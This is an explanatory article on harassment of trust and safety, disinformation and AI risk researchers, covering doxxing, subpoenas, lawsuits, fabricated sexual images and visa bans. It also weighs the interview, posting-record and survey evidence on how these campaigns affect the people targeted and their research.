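# Harassment of Trust and Safety and AI Risk Researchers

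## Who is targeted, by what means, and how harm can be shown

Trust and safety is the work of preventing abuse on online platforms. Its staff write rules, moderate content and deal with fraud, threats and child sexual abuse material. Researchers in universities and nonprofits study the same problems from outside, and a newer group studies serious harms from AI systems. Since about 2020, people in these fields have faced online threats, publication of their home addresses, fabricated sexual images, lawsuits, demands for their correspondence and, from 2025, bans on entering the United States. Many of the people behind the lawsuits and official inquiries reject the word harassment and say they are resisting censorship or using legal process open to anyone.

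The field is small, and much of its work involves scrutinising powerful companies and governments. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research (CITR), which defends outside research on technology companies, formed in 2022 after Meta demanded that two New York University researchers drop a study of disinformation on its service. It has roughly 500 individual and organisational members in 47 countries, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026). Someone who dislikes a finding can dispute it, or they can ignore it and make the researcher suffer for the work. When only a few people study a question, a few departures may leave nobody studying it. A list of incidents is not enough to show that this has happened.

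The underlying quarrel is about content moderation, which means deciding what a platform carries, labels, shows less often or removes. Chief Judge James Boasberg, who wrote the CITR opinion, described one camp that thinks such work makes online debate safer and another that regards it as "censorship by another name". Critics argue that a few private companies now host much of the country's political argument, so burying a post can silence a view about as well as a ban would. Some researchers alerted those companies to posts that broke their rules. AFP's *US disinformation researcher laments 'incredible witch hunt'* (2024) reported that critics accuse these researchers of colluding with the government to censor conservatives, which the researchers deny. Anyone who believes the accusation will regard a demand for a disinformation lab's emails as overdue oversight of people who had power over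 other people's speech.

### Three groups in different positions

Platform staff are the least visible of the groups targeted. *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* (Shulruff and Menking, 2026) draws on interviews with 47 current and former trust and safety professionals, mostly managers and directors. One said that most of her team, herself included, work under aliases. Some employers also pay for services that guard staff against doxxing, which means publishing someone's private details, such as a home address, so that others can reach them. An employer's protection tends to weaken when the job ends, and interviewees described layoffs that gutted their teams. In an essay reposted by Portside, Yoel Roth, Twitter's former head of trust and safety, described armed guards outside his home, months in hiding and repeated moves. Donald Trump had attacked him publicly while he worked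 there, and Elon Musk did so after he resigned.

Disinformation researchers study how false or misleading claims spread. Disinformation, unlike misinformation, implies an intent to deceive. These researchers publish under their own names, so they can seldom use aliases. Contract staff, students and nonprofit employees on short grants are easier to dismiss than tenured professors. The Association of Internet Researchers (AoIR, 2025) warns in its guide to risky research that scholars can follow every recommendation in it and still face serious threats. Legal protection varies enormously. A nonprofit of ten people could not afford what Stanford spent defending the staff and students of its Internet Observatory against three lawsuits, which was millions of dollars according to Newsio's *How trolls, lawsuits and layoffs led to a trust and safety winter* (2024).

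AI risk researchers study, test or campaign on serious harms from AI systems, in universities, nonprofits, evaluation bodies or AI companies. An employee of an AI company may have a good salary and in-house lawyers, but those lawyers work for the company whose systems the employee might want to criticise. Campaigners are free to speak and publicly known, but have almost no legal cover. OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, an advocacy group with three staff, according to one of them in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that the company described the subpoena as part of preserving evidence for its dispute with Musk.

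### The means

Published lists of harassment tactics overlap considerably. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research (2026) names tactics ranging from smear campaigns and doxxing to institutional pressure and legal intimidation. *Defending Europe's disinformation researchers* (2025), published by HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, sorts attacks in the United States and Europe into litigation, smears, coordinated online harassment and "free speech inversion", the portrayal of people who document manipulation as enemies of free expression. Its author's organisation helps defend such researchers, and the report's categories mix acts with motives. The two sides dispute the motives, so a list of acts alone is a better place to start.

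| Means | Who can use it | Main cost to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Online abuse and threats | Anyone; a public figure with many followers can set it off | Fear, lost time, security measures, sometimes a change of home |
| Doxxing | Anyone who finds the details | Safety at home, for relatives as well; nobody can fully take the details back |
| Synthetic abuse | Anyone with an image, video or voice tool | Humiliation, and the labour of proving a fake to employers and family |
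| Subpoena | A court, a party to a lawsuit, a committee of Congress, some state officials | Lawyers' fees, weeks of staff time, exposure of private correspondence |
| Lawsuit | Anyone who can pay for one | Fees and long uncertainty, even for a defendant who wins |
| Loss of data or funds | Platforms (data); governments, universities and foundations (money) | The project, and often the jobs that depend on it |
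| Immigration measures | A national government, against noncitizens only | The right to enter, stay or travel |

A harassment campaign consists of repeated hostile acts by several actors against a person or group, aimed at the target and not only at the target's claims. A single insulting reply or a scathing review of a paper is not a campaign. A clear example followed Poland's 2025 election, when, according to HIIG, hostile users posted the names, faces and personal information of researchers at the Polish institute NASK who had analysed disinformation during the vote. Synthetic abuse is abuse that uses AI-made images, video, audio or text, most often fabricated sexual images. Journalists face a similar kind of abuse. GIJN, a network of investigative reporters, lists malicious manipulation of photos, along with doxxing and physical threats, among the attacks that can push reporters out of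 the industry.

A subpoena is a legally binding demand for documents or testimony, and it can be served on someone who has done nothing wrong and is not a party to the dispute. A SLAPP, or "strategic lawsuit against public participation", is meant more to burden a critic with costs than to win. Anti-SLAPP laws let courts dismiss such suits early, before a critic has to bear the full burden of defending against them. HIIG describes a defamation suit against a French researcher who had written about foreign influence networks. The researcher won, but only after spending a lot of time, money and effort.

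Outside researchers get data from platforms through programming interfaces, company tools, scraping (automated copying of web pages) and legal rights. Companies that close one of these routes often cite users' privacy, sometimes with good reason. CAT Lab's *Sustainably Managing Risks and Threats to Independent Research on Technology and Society* (2024), based on interviews with 14 researchers outside universities, treats some of these appeals to privacy and ethics as more credible than others. It also finds that such appeals have deprived researchers of data and blocked some research outright. One remedy is a safe harbour, a promise in law or company policy not to punish researchers who work in good faith under stated rules.

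Immigration measures are the newest of these means. A policy that Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced in May 2025 came to expose noncitizens who work on moderation and disinformation to visa refusal and deportation. Boasberg suspended it in July 2026 while CITR's case proceeds.

### Telling scrutiny from harassment

Some of these acts, such as posting a researcher's address, need no test because no public purpose requires them. Subpoenas, lawsuits and official inquiries are harder to judge, because researchers who influence public debate ought to answer questions about their work. A workable test is to consider the stated purpose of the demand, how broad the demand is relative to that purpose, whether it singles out junior people, and whether the process ends in findings that others can check.

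U.S. courts have long considered the purpose and breadth of congressional investigations. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a union organiser who had told a House subcommittee freely about his own dealings with the Communist Party but refused to identify people he believed had since left it. The Court held that Congress has broad power to investigate, but that every inquiry must further a legitimate task of Congress. It also found that the subcommittee had never made clear what question it was investigating. In 2020, the Court reaffirmed in *Trump v. Mazars USA, LLP* that a congressional subpoena needs a valid legislative purpose and that Congress may not use one for law enforcement.

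The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1069* (2024) defines lawsuits as abusive when their main purpose is to prevent, restrict or penalise public participation and they pursue unfounded claims. Signs of that purpose include an excessive claim, several suits over similar matters by the same claimant or its associates, threats before or during the case, and delay in bad faith. Under this definition, a well-founded suit is not abusive, however much it harms the defendant. The directive covers only civil and commercial cases with a cross-border element, so it would not apply to a parliamentary inquiry. The same signs are still useful for assessing an inquiry, because they concern conduct that outsiders can observe, and motives mostly have to be inferred from conduct.

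It matters whether the people targeted are junior, because junior people are less able to defend themselves. A professor who signed a report can defend it, but a student who sorted posts for it one summer had no say in its conclusions and probably cannot afford a lawyer. Publishing the student's name therefore causes a lot of fear while giving the public little information.

Earlier attempts at a test like this drew criticism that also applies here. In *Transparency and Scrutiny vs. Harassment and Intimidation*, published by Shaping Tomorrow's World, Stephan Lewandowsky described the "red flags" that he and Dorothy Bishop proposed in *Nature* in 2016 for separating legitimate scrutiny of scientists from campaigns that imitate it. He did not offer them as definite criteria. A published reply, *Transparency much more complex*, called their framing simplistic and objected that it relied on testimony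 from a narrow range of invited experts. The objection is fair. The four questions here only suggest which way a case leans, their answers can conflict, and nobody can say whether a process will produce findings until it ends, by which time the target has already endured it.

In an invented case, a university lab of six people sent platforms lists of posts about voting that it judged false. A congressional committee now subpoenas four years of the lab's messages with any platform or federal agency, including those of its student assistants. On one reading, the committee is drafting a bill to limit officials' contact with platforms and needs to know whether agencies used the lab as a go-between. The four years cover two national elections, and the students' messages matter because the students sent the lists. On the other reading, the subpoena is harassment. The committee could get the relevant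 messages from the agencies, any leak will put the students' names on social media within a day, and sorting documents will keep the lab from working on the next election. Both readings fit every fact available on the day the subpoena arrives. Better evidence comes later, from whether the committee accepts a narrower set of messages, removes the students' names, and publishes findings that bear on the bill.

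In a real dispute with the same structure but the politics reversed, New Jersey's attorney general, a Democrat, subpoenaed First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a religious nonprofit that opposes abortion, in 2023. Religion Clause's *Pregnancy Resource Center Has Standing to Challenge Subpoena for Donor Records* (2026) explains that the state wanted donors' names and contact details so that it could ask a sample of them whether they had been misled into thinking that the centres provided abortions. Ms. Magazine's *Supreme Court Hands Antiabortion Crisis Pregnancy Center a Procedural Win* quotes the attorney general, who presented the subpoena as a check that the group was complying with state law. The group's lawyers at Alliance Defending Freedom stressed that the state asked for ten years of documents and cited no complaints, and that complying would have tied up several staff members for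 at least a month.

In April 2026 the Supreme Court held unanimously that First Choice could bring its challenge in federal court, because the demand could deter donors even before anyone handed over a document. The justices did not decide whether the subpoena was lawful, as King & Spalding's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* points out. The ruling may help liberal and conservative groups alike, according to Fritze's *Supreme Court lets faith-based pregnancy centers fight subpoena on First Amendment grounds*. Anyone who finds only one of the two demands abusive, New Jersey's or the invented committee's, should check whether that judgment rests on anything besides sympathy.

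### Three claims and their proof

Writing on this subject often fails to distinguish between the claims that harassment happened, that it changed someone's work, and that it weakened the field. Each claim needs different evidence, since harassment can happen without changing anyone's work, and a change in someone's work may not weaken the field.

Documents such as messages, subpoenas and court complaints can usually establish that the acts took place. The test is for deciding whether a particular legal demand counts as harassment.

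To show that harassment changed someone's work, one has to know what the person would otherwise have done. A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech or research because they fear the consequences, although nobody has forbidden it. It leaves few traces, so the evidence is mostly the person's own word, and a sceptic can reply that the fear was exaggerated. In the CITR case, government lawyers dismissed the members' fears as "ipse dixit anxiety", meaning anxiety supported only by the members' say-so, and argued that people who withdrew from CITR's work had done so by choice. Boasberg granted that the argument about choice had some force, but rejected it because the government had already acted against the leaders of two member organisations and had announced that it was ready to add names, which made withdrawal by people in the same work a predictable result. The ruling is preliminary,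 but its reasoning also applies to cases that never reach a court. A claim of chill is much stronger when someone has already carried out the threat against a person doing similar work, and stronger still if the frightened person would credibly return once the threat lifted.

Harm to the field as a whole is the hardest to show. Boasberg found an injury to one organisation, not to a whole area of research. When a harassed researcher drops a topic, someone else may take it up. Other pressures also weaken the field. *Seismic Shifts* (Jackson, Adler, Dougall and colleagues, 2023), which drew on 31 interviews, described layoffs shrinking platforms' trust and safety teams in the same period as a political assault on independent researchers. A fall in output after 2022 could come from either.

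Each kind of evidence supports some claims better than others. Interviews can show how harassment affects a person, but they are poor evidence of how common it is or who left. All but two of Shulruff and Menking's 47 interviewees still worked in the technology sector, so the study includes few people who had quit it. Surveys can estimate how common harassment is and what changes people report making, provided that those with bad experiences are not much more likely to respond. Case histories establish the order of events at one institution, but usually several causes are involved and hard to separate. Court files contain the demands themselves. Witnesses who lie in sworn declarations can be prosecuted, though one side's lawyers choose the witnesses. First-hand accounts published elsewhere are often detailed, but they lack that safeguard and come from people with a stake.

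Only field-wide counts of publications, grants and job postings are direct evidence of whether the field shrank, and they cannot by themselves establish why. Records of protections in use, such as legal defence funds and dismissals under anti-SLAPP laws, help with the more practical question of whether anything reduces the harm to people once they are targeted.

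## Interviews and posting records: how a harassment campaign works

In late 2020, Doerfler, Forte and colleagues interviewed 17 people who had experienced harassment. Their paper, *I'm a Professor, which isn't usually a dangerous job* (2021), examines how online harassment affects people whose work involves publishing knowledge. They finished the study before Congress began its inquiries into disinformation research and before the visa bans, but much of what happened later follows the pattern their interviewees described.

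### Seventeen interviews

The team started with personal contacts, asked them for referrals, and wrote to academics whose harassment had made the news. They also searched for websites that list researchers to complain about them. After 12 interviews, they decided they had too few junior people and too few conservatives, and recruited more. Of the final 17 interviewees, ten were women, eleven were in the United States, four were in Britain, and most were current university faculty. Eight seemed from the conversation to be liberals, and three described themselves as conservatives. Every member of the team had also experienced some harassment over their work, which may have made interviewees readier to talk and the team less detached.

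Doerfler and colleagues wrote that a relatively small fraction of researchers will ever face harassment over their work, but this is an impression, because they had sought out people who had been harassed. The sample also leans towards people who stayed in research. One professor described excellent doctoral students who had quit because they "weren't up to the battle", but the study does not include the students' own accounts.

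Doerfler and colleagues sorted harassers by what they seemed to want.

| Motive | Aim | Usual form | Typical harassers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | To stop the research | Private and persistent, with little interest in who the researcher is | Criminal or extremist groups under study; colleagues or administrators who fear for their field or its funding |
| Ideology | To discredit the research or the researcher | Public or private; the target's identity often serves as ammunition | Hate groups, political opponents, partisan outlets |
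| Performance | Amusement, or praise from others | Public and opportunistic, often about race or gender | Followers of an influencer, users of some message boards |

On this evidence, the volume of abuse is a poor guide to danger. Harassers who want to protect themselves tend to escalate when a first threat fails, and three interviewees had heard from the FBI about threats to their lives. Yet people facing this kind of harassment often reported less emotional harm than others, and women among them received fewer gendered attacks. Abuse about race or gender was harder to get over, even when it came from people who knew nothing about the research. A university that responds only to campaigns with the most abuse may therefore miss the most dangerous ones.

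The framework's weak point is that nobody interviewed the harassers. The team inferred motives from what harassers wrote and how their targets interpreted it, and many interviewees had encountered more than one kind of harasser. These inferences are least certain for people who presented their objections as political. Interviewees often thought bigotry was the real motive, which the objectors would presumably deny. Some hostile messages also contained a few valid criticisms of the research methods among the personal abuse. Researchers who discard these messages miss the criticism, though replying to them rewards the abuse.

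The hostility came from both the political left and right. Nine interviewees had seen accusations that their work was part of a grand conspiracy, which people on the right blamed on the "deep state" or a liberal agenda and people on the left blamed on the CIA or the military-industrial complex. A conservative student leader described intruders disrupting her group's online event about sexual violence. Her university had publicly condemned a similar attack on a Black student group but made no statement about this one. A conservative professor accused administrators of firing or disciplining people to appease a mob.

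### What it did to their work

Several interviewees gave up research topics. One member of a team that studied 4chan, an anonymous message board, liked his colleagues and had written one of his most cited papers with them, but decided to stay out of their future projects on such sensitive subjects. This is strong interview evidence of a chilling effect, because he had good career reasons to continue. A tenured woman had ideas for research on how people treat women online but chose to write about other things. Two others, a postdoc and a doctoral student when the harassment happened, had since become faculty members and deliberately avoided the kind of work that had set it off.

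Harassment also affects research in ways that a list of abandoned projects would not show. Some interviewees had waited for tenure before studying a contentious subject. Some studied an ideology to avoid studying the group that held it. Professors in computer science, where large teams are normal, ran big projects alone to keep students out of danger. One listed themself as first author on a follow-up paper to draw harassment away from the students who would normally have been listed first. Reviewers rejected a professor's grant applications partly because they contained no plan for keeping graduate students safe. That concern is reasonable, but it means a project can lose funding because of the harassers' reputation alone.

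Fear for other people limited interviewees more than fear for themselves. Parents said that worry about their children had kept them from doing some work, and two people without children said they would not do their present work if they had any. Other researchers may have continued studying the subjects that interviewees left, and the 4chan researcher's former teammates may well have carried on without him.

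### Remedies that failed

Most advice on online abuse is to become less visible, which is seldom practical for academics. Junior researchers need publications and a public profile to get tenure, and students have to be able to reach their professors. Anyone can look up a class schedule or walk into most campus buildings. One professor began receiving hate mail at a new home within a week of buying it, because the purchase was in public records.

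Fighting back brought its own problems. When one professor reported abusive tweets, Twitter notified the senders, who boasted when the company took no action. A law professor who talked publicly about her harassment said that it became far worse and that colleagues came to see her as aggressive. In one clear exception, a professor whose exhibition a politician had attacked set up a website, toured the country giving talks and won support from cultural and advocacy groups. The politician later lost re-election.

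Universities were often unprepared. One professor asked a large university's legal department about the risk of a libel suit and could not get even generic advice. Campus police refused to escort others, or charged the cost to their research grants. Several interviewees were the first at their institution to need a harassment policy and were then asked to help write it. Everyone who described this extra work was a woman.

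Interviewees whose institutions supported them were more optimistic and more likely to continue their work. Support may well be the reason, but the people who got it may also have had safer jobs to begin with.

Later interview studies have mostly dealt with neighbouring groups, and they qualify the earlier findings in two ways. Some of the trust and safety professionals Shulruff and Menking interviewed use aliases, which suggests that the vulnerability that comes with visibility has more to do with academic careers than with trust and safety work. CAT Lab's interviews with researchers outside universities put technology companies near the centre of the problem, whereas Doerfler's interviewees named no technology companies or congressional committees among their harassers. Few studies still follow the same people over time or compare countries, as Mede and Sokolovska argue in an editorial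 introducing a set of commentaries called *Scholars Under Attack*.

### The stages of a campaign

Kate Starbird, a co-founder of the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, had studied how online rumours target innocent people, such as election officials and the parents of shooting victims, for more than a decade when she became a target herself in 2023. *A Battle for Better Information* (Starbird, 2023) describes the harassment step by step, and the interviews help explain why each stage leads to the next.

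The work that led to her harassment began in 2020, when her team joined a larger project to counter false claims about how the US election was run. Her own group mostly published articles and threads about particular falsehoods. Others in the project asked state and local election officials about rumours, and told platforms about posts that seemed to break the companies' own rules on election content. By her account, she did not become a target until 2023. That delay is consistent with Doerfler's interviews, in which harassment over politically contested research typically started when a prominent person circulated the work, not necessarily when it was published. A lack of trouble in the week of publication is therefore little evidence that harassment won't follow.

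The next stage was an accusation that the project amounted to government censorship of conservatives. Starbird rejects this as a gross mischaracterisation. She says that the work was bipartisan, dealt only with election processes, and aimed to give people accurate information about voting. But her critics could point to the fact that people in the project did talk to election officials and did share posts with platforms. Whether officials used the researchers as go-betweens is a question for the inquiries. An accusation that contains a true fact is very hard to answer, because a flat denial would be false and the accurate reply takes several paragraphs that few people will read.

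Starbird writes that online conspiracy theorists produced the first misreadings from selected evidence and that online personalities then spread them. Doerfler and colleagues describe this spread using the researcher Alice Marwick's model, in which a well-connected person, the amplifier, accuses someone of a moral offence and that person's network harasses the accused. Nine interviewees had faced amplifiers who seemed to object sincerely. All nine had faced right-leaning amplifiers, and two had also faced left-leaning ones. Six interviewees described amplifiers who seemed to be after money or votes, including a website owner who turned research into inflammatory headlines and sold supplements to the readers. Starbird suspects a similar motive in her case and mentions newsletter subscriptions, but neither she nor the interviewees could be certain of the amplifiers' motives.

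The amplifier usually leaves the abuse to followers, so a platform that judges each post separately will punish some followers and not the amplifier. The followers may never have looked at the research, and by this stage a correction is unlikely to reach them or to matter much if it does. Some campaigns involve no amplification. A criminal group that wants to stop a study can threaten the researcher privately, and outsiders may never hear about it.

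The abuse then spreads to people around the target. Starbird reports physical threats, and she and her colleagues worried about their students' safety. Interviewees said harassers had contacted their collaborators, partners and departmental staff, and three felt guilty about what administrators had to listen to or read on their behalf. Some hid the worst of it from colleagues and family. This spread is a large part of why campaigns work, because a professor may be willing to put up with threats for the sake of research but has no right to make that decision for a student or a secretary.

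Pressure on the employer works differently, because a university has a reputation and donors to protect. One interviewee's communications office asked for a response to "very serious charges" that had appeared on Infowars, a far-right conspiracy site. Other press offices prepared their researchers for hostile interviews and handled the attention well. An institution's first reaction can determine whether outsiders find that pressuring it works, and the person responding has often never dealt with a campaign before.

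In Starbird's case the accusations reached Congress, where testimony put them on the public record. She calls this laundering and her critics would call it oversight, but the previous section's test of purpose and breadth is a fairer way to judge it. A claim that began on social media gains standing when a witness repeats it to a committee, and other outlets can then cite the hearing. Politicians had also entered some of the earlier campaigns. The attack on the exhibition included a threat to cut the museum's budget by a tenth.

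Starbird writes that, as a result, her team lost time and resources, went quiet on social media for a while, and turned down interviews. Their research continued, with dozens of students and staff, as did their rapid analysis of election rumours. The main effect was that the team spoke less in public, which is a real loss for a project meant to warn voters quickly, though much smaller than the closure of a laboratory. Another cause was that X had priced academics out of data they had relied on for years. Starbird was also a party to the dispute, writing a year before an election, and had reasons to stress both the damage and her team's resolve. Other people can check her order of events, but they have no comparable way to check her beliefs about her opponents' motives.

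### What posting records can add

Interviewees may misremember or exaggerate how far they withdrew, but posting records show what people posted at the time. For *The Chilling*, Wang, Umashankar and colleagues (2025) collected about 3.08 million tweets from 2018 to 2022, made up of posts by 13 female journalists and the replies to them. They chose women who had at least 11,000 followers and whom news reports had identified as targets of abuse. Five were from China, three from India, two from Britain, and one each from the United States, Pakistan and Lebanon.

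Two people labelled about 5,000 replies per journalist as coming from attackers, supporters or bystanders. They agreed on 70% of the first batch, then discussed their differences until they agreed on everything. The team trained a model on these labels, using the text of each reply and its place in the conversation, then had it classify the rest. The model was 82% accurate on labelled replies. For each post, the team calculated the share of replies that were attacks and how long the journalist waited before posting again.

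When attacks made up more than 80% of the replies, the next post typically came about 23.5 hours later than it otherwise would have. The median wait was about 46 hours both after posts with no attacks and after posts where attacks made up less than a fifth of the replies. A statistical test put the odds of a gap this large arising by chance at about five in 100 million, but that overstates the strength of the evidence because the test treats every post as independent, although all the posts come from 13 people. Wang and colleagues also contradict themselves at one point, describing the waits after heavily attacked posts as slightly shorter.

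Even if the delay is real, the attacks may not have caused it. Wang and colleagues mention political events, editorial schedules and personal habits as other possible influences. A journalist who rarely posts might also attract more hostility when she does, and pooling her with frequent posters would then produce an apparent delay even if nobody changed their behaviour. The team's breakdown by journalist helps somewhat with the pooling problem, since most of the women tended to wait longer after heavy attacks, though a few seemed indifferent.

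Longer gaps between posts could also increase the share of attacks, rather than the other way around. The share covers the whole conversation, which can include replies that arrived after the journalist posted again. A post that stays at the top of her page for three days gives hostile accounts more time to find it than one she follows up within the hour. Comparing the same journalist's posts on similar subjects would help. A better test would be to find a time when abuse fell for an unrelated reason, such as a change in the platform's rules, and see whether she posted again sooner.

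The posting records fit what harassed people say about themselves, and this agreement has some value because the two kinds of evidence have different faults. But a day's silence doesn't show that someone has dropped a subject, and these were journalists, whose jobs require them to keep posting. A sample of 13 known targets also can't show how much abuse is normal. *Shooting the Messenger* (2025) examined a wider sample of 60,684 replies to 200 Spanish journalists and media outlets around the general election of July 2023, and described harassment as a "minor but systemic issue". Insults and political hate were the most common forms, and they were aimed more at individuals than at institutions. The two studies are compatible, since abuse can be relentless for a few members of a profession even if it is uncommon across the profession as a whole.

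Posting records also bear on whether anyone plans these campaigns. HIIG argues that attacks on European disinformation researchers follow a coordinated strategy that began in fringe and extremist circles in the United States. Wang and colleagues found that attackers tended to reply to people and topics close to their own interests, but they had no evidence of planning and called the pattern "implicit coordination". Followers of one influencer can look organised because they all read the same accusation on the same day. Similar campaigns in several countries could come from a shared strategy or from people copying what worked elsewhere. Public posts alone will seldom show which, because any planning would happen in private messages.

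*The global decline of research communications in the disinformation field*, published by Elephant in the Lab, tracked research institutions' posts containing words such as "misinformation" and "content moderation" from June 2024 to June 2025. It left out institutions that study only disinformation, because a fall is easier to interpret when an institution is still posting about its other work. This is a sensible design, but the period runs from before a US presidential election to well after it, and interest in false election claims would fall over those months even if nobody were afraid.

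### Fabricated sexual images

Synthetic abuse is older than the current image generators. By 2020, Doerfler and colleagues' interviewees had already reported blackmail with intimate images, some of them doctored. Making a convincing fake then took some skill or patience, but by the middle of the decade it took neither. When police investigated James Strahler, an Ohio man who harassed former partners and other women, he had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based AI models on his phone, according to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. His crimes had nothing to do with research, so the case shows how many tools one person with a grudge can gather but not how often people use them against researchers.

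Easy-to-use tools matter most when followers pile on. People who harass for amusement or praise seldom make much effort, and they tend to attack a target's sex or race because that is easy. Making a fake sexual image used to be too much trouble for most of them. Unlike an insult, a fake image also leaves the target having to convince other people that it is false.

The main federal remedy in the United States is the Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images without consent, whether the images are authentic or synthetic (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026). Threatening to publish them is also a crime (Cole, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, 2026), so the law now covers the kind of blackmail that Doerfler's team recorded. Sites that host user-posted material must let people report such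 images, and must remove an image and its duplicates within 48 hours of a valid request. The civil penalty for failing to do so is $53,088 per violation (Orrick, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online*, 2026).

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, began enforcing the Take It Down Act's platform rules in May 2026. It had already sent reminders to companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, according to the ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). It then sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer AI image-manipulation tools and seemed to have no proper removal process, according to GRC Report's *FTC Escalates Take It Down Enforcement With New Warnings*. FTC staff noted in the template for such letters that they had not formally determined that the recipient broke the law. The agency also opened a complaints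 website. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) advised people to use the site when a platform has not acted after 48 hours.

In September 2026 Strahler became the first person sentenced after a conviction under the Act. He received 15 years, most of which probably reflects his other guilty pleas, to cyberstalking and to producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse. Federal authorities also seized two web domains that hosted forged sexual images, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports that the women in those images were famous. A case involving a little-known researcher whose image appears on a small site would be harder, and a better test of whether the law works for people in this field.

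Cole reports that defenders of online speech worry that people will misuse the removal rule's strict deadline and that it will lead to censorship. Their concern is reasonable, because a platform that risks a large fine for leaving an image up has good reason to delete it before checking it. Minnesota instead banned "nudification" technology itself. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued to block the ban in July 2026. Masnick (2026) condemns both the tools and the use of Grok to depict real people, including children, in bathing suits, but thinks the ban is so broad that it is clearly unconstitutional.

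For a researcher in the middle of a campaign, fast removal is likely to matter more than prosecution. Local police first charged Strahler in January 2025, and he went on harassing women after his release. Federal agents arrested him that June, and a court sentenced him 20 months after the first charges. The Act covers only intimate images, so the 48-hour rule would not apply to a fabricated recording of a researcher admitting to fraud, which could do just as much damage with an employer.

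## Surveys: how many researchers are harassed and how many change their work

Doerfler and colleagues had the impression that only a small fraction of researchers will ever face harassment over their work. In surveys that asked about attacks or threats, between 38% and 77% of respondents had experienced some. Both could be right, because the surveys went mostly to people in exposed positions, and people with something to report had more reason to reply. The percentages depend on who received the survey, who replied and how the questions were worded, and people who quote the results tend to leave out these details.

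### The people who did not answer

In March 2022, the journal *Science* published the results of a survey about harassment that it had sent to 9,585 researchers who had published on COVID-19. Only 510 answered. Of those, 38% reported attacks, on social media or by other means, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Threats against scientists researching the novel coronavirus*.

That is about 194 people. If none of the 9,075 people who did not respond had been attacked, the true share among everyone invited was 194 out of 9,585, or 2%. If all of them had been, it was 9,269 out of 9,585, or 97%. The responses alone are consistent with any share in between.

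Neither extreme is believable, but the share of attacked researchers can be estimated for any assumed ratio between the two groups' reply rates. The respondents included 194 attacked researchers and 316 others, which is odds of 0.61. Dividing those odds by the ratio of the attacked researchers' reply rate to the others' gives the odds for everyone invited. If attacked researchers were three times as likely to reply, the odds fall to 0.20, meaning that 17% of those invited had been attacked. About 12% of the attacked researchers and 4% of the others would then have replied, which is not far-fetched for an emailed questionnaire about harassment.

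The bias could also produce an undercount. Someone who has had a year of threats may not open a stranger's email about threats, and someone who has left research may never see it. If attacked researchers were half as likely to reply as others, the true share would be 55%. Surveyors could check by following up with a random sample of nonrespondents until most of them answer, but this is slow and expensive.

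### Scientists who speak in public

*Science* wrote to anyone who had published on the virus, while two other surveys covered scientists who had dealt with the media. In 2021 *Nature* surveyed more than 300 researchers, mostly in Britain, Germany and the United States, who had talked to journalists about COVID-19. Of these, 15% had received death threats and 22% threats of physical or sexual violence. *Nature*'s publisher acknowledges in *Raising concern over intimidation of scientists in the pandemic* that the respondents selected themselves by answering an emailed invitation.

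A Spanish survey used a complete list of scientists and had a better response rate. Science Media Centre Spain, which puts journalists in touch with experts, wrote to all 1,405 scientists it had contacted as sources between 2022 and July 2024, and 237 (17%) replied. *From visibility to vulnerability* (Eizmendi-Iraola and Peña-Fernández, 2026) reports that 51% of respondents had faced at least one form of attack in the previous five years after communicating science. The questionnaire listed ten forms, from insults to death threats, so the 51% could include people who had received a single rude comment. Threats of violence were rare. More than 80% of respondents still described their media work as a positive or very positive experience.

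Attacks were reported by 56.9% of women and 46.2% of men. Judging by the percentages, 102 women and 132 men answered, and in groups that small a gap of this size would arise by chance about one time in ten. There is stronger evidence that women received more comments on their appearance, which nine women and only one man reported. Women also faced more doubts about their competence, while men more often faced accusations of dishonesty or conflicts of interest.

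Women reported telling nobody in 55% of their answers, and men in 43%. Those percentages only fit totals of 122 and 157, more than the number of people who took part, so they probably count incidents rather than individuals. Either way, a university that relies on formal complaints will miss about half of what happens.

### CITR's 91 respondents

The most often quoted figures about technology researchers come from CITR's *The State of Independent Technology Research 2025*. Nearly 70% of its respondents reported threats or risks of some kind, 60% had trouble getting the data they needed and 85% named funding as their greatest challenge. CAAD, a coalition that campaigns against climate disinformation, says the evidence came from "nearly 500 researchers in 45 countries".

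The survey had 91 respondents, according to Samuel (2025), who writes as one of the people who ran it in *The Future of Platform Research Depends on Collective Action*. The three percentages therefore represent roughly 55, 77 and 63 people. The larger figure is almost certainly CITR's membership, which TechBullion's *Global Study Flags Alarming Decline in Independent Tech Research* gives as nearly 500 across 45 countries. Even if every respondent was a member, about four in five members did not take part.

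The figure of nearly 70% is the most relevant to harassment but also the vaguest. AoIR's *New CITR report on The State of Independent Technology Research*, an announcement CITR's co-founder Rebekah Tromble sent to an academic mailing list, refers to "safety or security threats". Samuel writes of safety concerns, and TechBullion of personal or professional risks, including harassment, legal threats and surveillance. These descriptions aren't equivalent, because a researcher can have safety concerns without having been threatened, or face professional risks without feeling unsafe.

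The respondents also work under very different conditions. Samuel mentions Venezuelan researchers whose computers the police confiscated, Palestinian researchers monitored with spyware, and people studying internet shutdowns amid armed conflict in the Democratic Republic of Congo. A single percentage combines these dangers with very different ones, such as a subpoena to an American university.

In the survey, 85% of respondents named funding as their greatest challenge, which complicates its use as proof that harassment is shrinking the field. That figure is not strictly comparable with the harassment figure, which counts people who reported an experience. The causes are also hard to separate. According to Samuel, some philanthropies have backed away from research on platform governance because they find it too "controversial", and these funders may be reacting to the same campaigns that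 frighten researchers. But a lab that closes for lack of money would probably have closed even if nobody had threatened its staff.

### Security researchers and journalists

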